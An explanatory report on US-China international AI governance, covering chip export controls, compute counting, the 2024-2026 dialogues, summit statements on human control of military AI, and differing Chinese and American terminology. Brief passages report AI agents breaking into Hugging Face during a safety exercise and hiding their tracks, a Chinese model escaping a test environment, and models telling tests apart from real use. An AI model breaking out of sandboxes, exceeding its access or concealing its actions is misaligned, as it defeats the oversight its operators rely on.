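# Approaches to international governance of AI with China

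## What would the United States and China be governing, and with what instruments?

International governance of artificial intelligence with China means the talks, shared rules and binding agreements that the United States and China could use to manage the risks of advanced AI together. The two countries make the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In September 2026 their governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. People in and around Washington disagree about how much further to go, if at all.

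The White House calls the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (both texts are quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). President Trump dislikes the word AI and coined the replacement, so in official American usage "super intelligence" now covers AI of every kind. Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every field, and proposals to ban superintelligence use the word in this sense.

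### Models, chips and export controls

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer science questions and operate a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build such a model in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

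Training an AI model produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Newer systems, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, take much more compute to run. Compute is the processing power that chips supply.

Some companies keep the file on their own servers, where they can watch what users ask for and cut off access. Others publish it, making the model open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Chinese companies have typically published theirs, and American businesses use these models because they are cheap and perform well enough, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Nobody can recall the published copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a closed model.

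Most proposals for governing AI start with chips, for reasons set out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Data, algorithms and trained models are information that people can copy and pass on, but chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to deliver. A large training site is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Officials can measure and report how much computing a set of chips can do. Very few firms can make them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership*.

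The counting is simple arithmetic. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, each of which is one FLOP:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time

An Nvidia H100, a common reference chip, performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in a number format often used in training. A hundred thousand of them running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) could do at most about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Real runs achieve only part of that because chips spend time waiting for data. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran can still calculate the most computation anyone could have used for training there.

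American regulators already write rules this way. A November 2026 rule on foreign data centres sets its threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s, which works out to 16,000 units per chip. Analysts do the same conversion when they express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents.

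A weakness of chip counts is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have brought models to a high level with as few as 1,000 examples obtained this way. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but it lets a follower catch up with far less compute than the leader used. A limit on compute therefore constrains the leading country more than the one behind. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models in "malicious campaigns", and Beijing called the accusation groundless.

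Washington's main tool so far has been export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and some AI models to China. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and sellers of controlled goods must apply to the Commerce Department for a licence. The controls on AI chips date from October 2022. The department used to presume it would deny licences for Nvidia's H200, which was the company's second-best AI chip when Trump agreed to its sale in December 2025. In January 2026 it began to judge these applications case by case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. The best chips remain off limits. The Netherlands and Japan, which also supply chipmaking tools, have cooperated in restricting them.

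In 2026 the United States extended its controls to remote access to chips and to AI models. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that such access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of the year. The November rule requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that rents Chinese companies more than the 750-chip threshold. In June the Commerce Department had gone further and ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not identify foreign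 users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction.

The United States imposes all of these export controls unilaterally, so they are a substitute for agreement with China, but it could also offer to relax them in negotiations.

### Four dangers

Criminals and terrorists could use AI for attacks that once took rare skill. The evidence is strongest for hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The evidence is thinner for biological weapons. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons, but it is still hard to judge how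 much the difficulty of obtaining materials limits them.

AI misuse crosses borders because people can get models from other countries. Even if Washington made every American company screen its users, a criminal in Ohio could still download a Chinese model. Beijing has the same problem, since Chinese researchers reach American models through overseas proxies. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) suggests that one country acting alone could partly address this by requiring cloud companies and websites that distribute models to refuse any foreign open-weight model without a safety certificate. The requirement would not affect copies already on private machines.

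Loss of control is a harm nobody intends, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that systems of the time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also noted that models increasingly told tests apart from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. A more concrete warning came in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their tracks. Much of the worry concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors with less and less human involvement. An agent loose on the internet can reach computers in any country, so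 a government that secures every laboratory on its own soil is still exposed to agents from the other country's laboratories.

Accidental military escalation involves two states. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes how an autonomous system might do something that the other side reads as an attack, triggering an automated defence and an exchange too fast for any human to step in. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that China's armed forces want AI partly to make decisions faster than an adversary, and that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error would start or widen a war. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has worked out how likely it is. A country can keep humans in charge of its own weapons, but it cannot make the other side do the same or ensure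 that the other side recognises an accident as an accident.

The last danger is the race itself, which makes the others worse. Fast development gives companies a commercial reason to put speed ahead of risk management, and rivalry between states adds a patriotic one. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown for the sake of safety but also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. Either government could order its own companies to slow down, but its rival would then gain ground. A country with a large enough lead might be able to accept that for a while, which is one reason why the size of the lead matters so much in Washington.

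### Instruments, from weakest to strongest

Governments have a range of instruments for dealing with these dangers together, and each step up asks a party to surrender more.

| Instrument | How it works | What a party gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial talks (Track II) | Scientists, former officials and company staff meet without authority to commit anyone. | Almost nothing, since a government can disown whatever its experts say. |
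| Official dialogue (Track I) | Government delegations exchange views on risks and how to test for them. | Some privacy about what it fears and how much it knows. |
| Joint statement | Leaders publish a shared principle, with no penalty for breaking it. | The freedom to contradict the principle without embarrassment. |
| Incident hotline | Each side warns the other of dangerous AI accidents and answers questions about them. | Secrecy about its own failures at the moment when they are most awkward. |
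| Matching domestic rules | Each country requires similar safety tests of its own companies, under its own law. | Its companies' freedom to release models without passing those tests. |
| Verified binding limit | Both accept a ceiling on what they may build, and each can check the other. | AI capabilities it could otherwise have had, and secrecy about its chips and data centres. |

A hotline is the standard example of a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misjudgement without limiting what either side may build. Even a modest hotline needs some domestic regulation, which is more preparation than its place in the table suggests. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents,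 and then agree on how bad an incident must be before one notifies the other.

The United States and China may not need a treaty to adopt matching rules. MacCarthy proposes that a neutral technical body write standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and that authorised auditors test every model against them before release. China could adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. Without a treaty, though, either country could repeal its rules whenever it liked.

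Only the verified limit includes checks that do not depend on trust. The most complete version is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban training above a set threshold, gather chips together under monitoring, track chip production and restrict some research. The treaty is expected to be reached in stages, with the two countries first testing verification methods on a small scale.

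A stronger instrument is not always better for a given danger. Mistaken escalation can happen when one side lacks an explanation for what the other has done, and a hotline can supply one within minutes. But a hotline does nothing about the AI race, which would require some understanding between the two countries about how fast, or how far, each of them builds.

### Four positions

Supporters of dialogue alone want the two governments to compare risks and testing methods without bargaining over limits. Those who put the American lead first would widen it, chiefly through export controls, before Washington negotiates anything. Supporters of pacing want both countries to slow gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Advocates of a treaty want a verified ban on superintelligence, or a verified delay in building it, that binds both countries and eventually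 others.

Few people fit just one of these descriptions. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that export controls on chips and chipmaking tools are among the United States' most powerful instruments for keeping its lead. McGuire also thinks talks with Beijing can help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI.

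## What have the two governments agreed so far?

The two governments have put very little about AI in writing. They have affirmed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they have agreed to hold a dialogue and to open a channel for reporting incidents. No published text limits what AI systems either country may build. Officials have described further agreements, including one on AI in military operations, but only in interviews and speeches.

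### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement, shared project or new rules, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In separate summaries, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

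The US delegation included Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, with the science ministry and the internet regulator in supporting roles. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame this mismatch between the delegations for the discussion drifting from AI risks into politics and trade.

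Geopolitechs gives a different reading, in which Beijing seems to have treated the AI talks much as it had treated climate talks, as another way to steady a shaky relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel on safety and misuse. If that is right, better-matched delegations would be of limited help, because the two governments wanted different things from the talks.

At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In July 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

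The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces could still use AI to detect incoming missiles, carry messages between headquarters or draw up a list of targets for a president to choose from. It was also not a formal agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its own restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the policy sensible for itself, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. Neither government had to give up anything it wanted, so the statement is weak evidence that they could agree on limits that require concessions. It also means that neither has much reason to go back on it.

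The Geneva channel and the State Department's envoy post both ended with the change of administration in Washington in January 2025. One person who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue recalled a "far more laissez-faire" attitude and little interest, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). For the next year or so, the two governments' bargaining over AI was mostly about chips.

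After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, both sides said they would keep advancing mutually beneficial cooperation in AI, according to Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). Sun takes this as a sign that Washington sees the need to engage China on AI whichever party is in power. One phrase is weak evidence for that, and the two governments held no official dialogue on AI for almost eleven months after the meeting.

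### Why the talks restarted

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, the company gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. Project Glasswing, as the scheme was called, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

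Both governments had reason to worry. An American company had a tool for finding security flaws in software, and Chinese institutions could not use it to check their own. Washington had to consider what would happen when criminals got hold of a similar model. By early May, American officials were quietly exploring an emergency channel with Beijing ahead of Trump's state visit. MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point, and the timing supports this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also mentioned the model's sudden jump in ability in the television interview in which he announced that the two countries would start talking.

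Bessent gave that interview to CNBC during the Beijing summit in mid-May. He said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to make sure non-state actors did not get hold of powerful models, but he did not say what the protocol would contain. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that these were hard to put in place while the two countries were competing.

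The official American record of the summit includes none of this. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers trade and investment boards, 200 Boeing aircraft, rare earths and beef, but does not mention AI. Beijing made the formal announcement on 19 May. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI.

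Bessent's aim seems the easiest for the two countries to share, since neither wants terrorists to have these models and neither gives up a military advantage by saying so. But it conflicts with the Chinese practice of publishing model weights, which non-state actors can download. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to press China on this in the talks, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back its companies. A protocol that excluded open models could still cover how to test a model before release, but it could not achieve Bessent's stated aim.

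The United States then complicated its own position by restricting two of Anthropic's models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off both Fable 5 and the stronger Mythos 5. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States.

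Washington was preparing to discuss with Beijing the dangers of AI models that Washington had just barred Chinese researchers from using. One argument for giving Chinese institutions access is defensive, since they could use the models to repair their own software. But the consultant Paul Triolo calls the idea "politically radioactive" in the United States, and MacCarthy and Schonander want it left off the agenda.

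### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first AI talks of Trump's second term in New York on 20 September. They discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, and they proposed a standing dialogue, as Lianhe Zaobao reported in *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. Expectations had been low. Triolo had predicted in July that the two sides might settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Neither government has published a definition since the talks.

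China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", in a briefing that Global Times covered in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This venue fixes the Geneva mismatch at the top, because the economic chief on each side now faces the other. But MacCarthy and Schonander had asked for technical experts from the agencies that deal with AI, and for a firm separation between AI safety and export controls. It is hard to keep chips out of the conversation in a forum that exists to settle trade disputes.

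Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own list of results afterwards, and the American one is *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026). The AI passages in both lists are only a few sentences long, and ChinaTechNews quotes them.

| Point | White House text | Chinese government text |
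|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Both agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Both agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
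| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

Apart from the vocabulary, the two versions are so close that the drafters must have worked from shared wording. The two countries promise only to exchange views and set up a channel. Neither government has to report any particular incident, show the other its test results or change a law. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

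The difference between "SI" and "AI" got more attention than it deserves for now, because the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind and the two texts therefore cover the same systems. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term, but China's foreign ministry did not confirm this. The ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could seek consensus as the technology develops, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. That is a polite way of declining to adopt the term.

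The difference would become a problem in a more precise agreement. If the two governments wrote a rule that applied only to "SI", an American official could apply it to a customer-service chatbot, while a researcher would think it covered nothing yet built. The negotiators would have to define the term, and so far they have not defined any terms.

Both leaders also described limits to the cooperation. Xi said at the White House that AI must always stay under human control. The day after the visit ended, Trump said that he did not want to integrate AI development with China and that the United States wanted to keep its technological advantage.

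Bessent has since described a fuller programme than the September texts contain. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods would be more useful than exchanging views, but for now this is only the US side's expectation.

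### Shenzhen and the claim about military AI

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for closer cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The two agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account does not cover military uses of AI.

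Trump told NBC the same day that he and Xi both thought some limits on super intelligence, at least minimal ones, would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 reported in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He also rejected global regulation of AI at the summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

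The next day Bessent made a much bigger claim on CNBC, saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, but VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

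The claim therefore rests on one American official's word. It may well be true, since leaders do agree on things that their staffs leave out of a summary, and Xi's line about human control lends it some support. But the evidence from Lima is stronger. The White House published the sentence on nuclear weapons, and Chinese scholars such as Sun treat it as a consensus that binds both sides. The Chinese summary from Shenzhen includes only Xi's general principle, which Beijing applies to all AI, military or not.

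Bessent also described the agreement's scope in three different ways within one interview. He first said it applied to "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and then that no major military operation should be "launched" without a human being involved. The broadest version would require a person to take part whenever software picked a target or rerouted a supply convoy, while the narrowest would let a general approve the start of a campaign and leave the rest to machines.

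Several of the words have no definition:

- "Major". Neither government has explained which operations count, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. A strike on a single ship in the Taiwan Strait could be a minor action to the side that ordered it and a major one to the side that lost the ship.
- "Involved". Centrum.cz asks in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. An officer who has ten seconds to accept a machine's recommendation is involved, but hardly in charge.
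- "Autonomous". Air defences can already fire without waiting for a person, because a missile may arrive before anyone could decide. Bessent did not say whether the rule exempts defence.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must remain with people, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. A rule that leaves those limits undefined does little to prevent this, since an army could formally comply while its officers approved whatever the software proposed. The two governments have also not said how they would check each other's compliance.

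### Extending the nuclear principle

Five months before Shenzhen, Sun Chenghao proposed a slower way to build on Lima. Sun warned against rushing into detailed military talks, because nuclear forces are too sensitive for either side to open up and neither trusts the other enough. Sun thought it would be better to widen and deepen the principle the two leaders had already accepted.

Sun suggests two ways to widen the principle. China and the United States could persuade the other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt it, and could promote it through the United Nations. They could also extend it from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems that serve as powerful deterrents. Sun does not list these systems, and thinks unofficial experts should first work out which ones to include.

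To deepen the principle, experts would divide weapon systems and conflict scenarios into stages of deployment and decision, and identify the particular risk that AI brings at each one. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and thinks the two sides should also weigh AI's possible benefits. They would then look for red lines that both could accept. This work would fill the gap left by the Lima wording, because most of the ways AI could contribute to a nuclear mistake come before the decision to launch.

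The agreement Bessent described is much broader than Sun's plan because it would cover conventional war as well as strategic weapons. It has had none of the preparation that Sun thought a narrower agreement needed.

The Shenzhen summit was also an opportunity to pursue the first of Sun's ideas, because President Putin was there. Trump, Xi and Putin signed a joint declaration repeating that nuclear war must never be fought and promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A commitment to human control of nuclear weapons would have fitted easily in that declaration. But Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists the subjects they agreed on as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the reach of international courts and nuclear war, and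 AI is not on the list.

The two armed forces have also been talking. Defence officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington at the start of November, and a working group on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month. The two sides are also trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, though disagreement within the Trump administration has slowed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). These officials could turn a principle about military AI from their leaders into instructions for ships and aircraft, but there is no public sign that they have been asked to.

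### The next round of the dialogue

Both September texts called for another exchange by the end of November. The only report to give a date, udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, said that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were discussing its agenda and participants. As of early December, no report in the English- or Chinese-language press has confirmed that the meeting took place.

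The governments may not regard this as a missed deadline. When the White House text came out, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took "the next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, the two countries kept their promise on 19 November, although by Trump's account nobody defined anything in the conversation. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

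## What does China want from AI governance, and does it keep its agreements?

Beijing has said much more about how the world should govern AI than about what it wants from the United States. On 3 September 2026, about two weeks before the New York talks, Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the Chinese government had published no clear agenda for them, so Washington was proposing many of the topics. Xiao is deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University, so this criticism comes from within China's policy world. The government's aims are clearer in a speech Xi gave in July and in what Chinese scholars and state media wrote around the talks.

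### Stated aims

Xi spoke on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in what Sheehan (*Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, 2026) calls his most in-depth discussion of AI to date. In the official English text (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026), he asked countries to encourage open-source AI and to make sure that AI is "secure and controllable". He said they should pass laws and build monitoring, early-warning and emergency systems so that AI always stays under human control. He also said that AI should not erode the differences between civilisations, and that countries should agree on global rules by consensus, with an important role for the United Nations and help for poorer countries.

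Right after the passage on human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Beijing usually describes American export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the two governments to keep AI safety separate from the dispute over chips, but the speech suggests that Beijing sees them as one subject.

The essays Tsinghua published in June are more specific. Xiao asks for better communication about major AI incidents, joint discussion of how to test models, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations (Xiao and colleagues). Sun Chenghao proposes that the two countries develop a shared way to classify and rank risks, including loss of control and terrorists' use of AI, which Sun hopes would make them "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. The proposals also cover unemployment, disaster forecasting and sharing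 basic algorithms with poorer countries. Neither scholar proposes a limit on how capable a model either country may build. In April, Xue Lan, who advises the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, went further and called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down, though other Chinese experts reject a slowdown, according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026).

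The bluntest statement came on 30 August from Yuyuantantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV that often signals official thinking. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the post set two conditions for "substantive" talks:

- The two sides must together draw a line between "genuine security threats" and "mere technological competition".
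- Washington must show that its own AI companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits that it wants Chinese companies to accept.

Threats are hard to separate from competition. If chip sales and distillation count as competition, the United States loses its security argument for restricting them, but if they count as threats, China has accepted the case for the controls it wants to remove. Some products also fit both categories. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, is an American company's product and a possible weapon against Chinese networks.

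The demand about American companies looks easier to meet. The Yuyuantantian post asked Washington to publish its rules and submit its companies to outside audits, but the federal framework for vetting new models is secret, and an Illinois law won't require independent audits of frontier models until January 2028. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that the United States has already mostly met the demand. That is too generous, although the Commerce Department did restrict Mythos and Fable, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6 model. Washington does have one good answer to the charge of double standards, because the secret framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, which for now makes American rules stricter on American models.

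Chinese officials went to New York three weeks after the post, although Washington had not publicly met either condition. Either Beijing meant the conditions as a starting point for negotiation, or it did not consider an exchange of views substantive.

### The same words with different meanings

Both governments now say that AI must be safe and under human control, but they do not necessarily mean the same thing.

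| English term | Chinese term | Usual meaning in American AI safety debates | What Chinese officials may also mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security | *anquan* (安全) | Safety is about preventing accidents, and security is about stopping attackers | Both at once, including the security of the state |
| Controllable | *kekong* (可控) | People can direct, correct and shut down the system | The party has political control, or the technology is made in China |
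| Loss of control | *shikong* (失控) | An AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it | Dangerous knowledge gets out, or people hand their judgement to machines |

Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security. An interpreter has to choose between them each time. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, explains that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

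"Loss of control" can mislead even more, because it looks like a technical term. A Chinese AI safety framework that China Daily described in 2025 uses it to mean losing control over *knowledge* of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which extremists could get from a model. An American researcher would call that misuse, because the model does what its user asks.

Xi's speech in July does seem to include the American meaning. Arcesati counts it as Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically, and notes that Xi also spoke of "inherent" risks, which could mean flaws in the models themselves. But Arcesati is not sure that Chinese leaders worry about AI pursuing its own goals. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech defined human control more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement and power.

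If the two governments signed an agreement requiring all advanced AI to be "secure and controllable", an American official might check whether the operators could shut a model down. A Chinese official could, without breaking the agreement, cite the same phrase to require Chinese chips in government data centres or to censor a chatbot. Experts at Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution in Washington have worked on this problem, holding 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019 and publishing three reports on AI terminology. The governments have adopted none of these definitions in their published texts.

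### Chips and American models

China's most obvious interest is relief from export controls. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on the country's AI. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Smaller proposals reflect the same interest. When Global Times, a state-run newspaper, asked Chinese experts in October about opportunities for cooperation, they suggested licensing patents, selling Chinese models through American cloud companies, and continuing talks on chips.

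Any proposal that combines safety with chip controls therefore looks to Beijing like a way of holding China down. Amodei's September essay asked for both a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. According to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), the foreign ministry called this fearmongering, and a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally wary of agreements with a technologically superior country. This is partly because stronger powers imposed "unequal treaties" on China in the 19th century. Officials now worry about a deal that would lock the country into second place.

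Beijing also fears what Americans might deliberately do with AI. Officials see Anthropic's Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and ask why the company denies China access to it for ordinary purposes, according to Bloomberg's sources in *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (The Business Times). Wu Xinbo of Fudan University worries more generally that American AI companies could pass customers' data to the US government or military.

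The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing may also fear an AI system that causes chaos across China, because it could threaten the Communist Party's core interest, staying in power. The party probably thinks it has its own laboratories under control, so it would see a greater danger in an American company that rushed out a model under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing would have a purely selfish reason to want to know how Washington supervises American laboratories.

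This argument is plausible, but it is an American inference about what the party "likely perceives", and no Chinese official has made it in public. Recent events partly support it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from an American company. But Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, broke out of a test environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Beijing would therefore be wrong to think that the danger comes only from American AI.

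### What China regulates without being asked

China's domestic rules are better evidence of its priorities than its speeches, because the government writes them for its own reasons and Chinese companies bear the cost. China began regulating AI early, and Sheehan (2023) judged in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that Beijing was leading the world in regulating algorithms and chatbots. The July 2023 rule on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", in Webster's translation. Webster finds the rules for AI services hosted in China unusually well developed, above all on political censorship and monitoring.

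Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina that Beijing puts only modest requirements on the underlying models and concentrates on how companies apply them. While Chinese models lagged, officials saw the dangers of the models themselves as distant. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. A few months later, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models.

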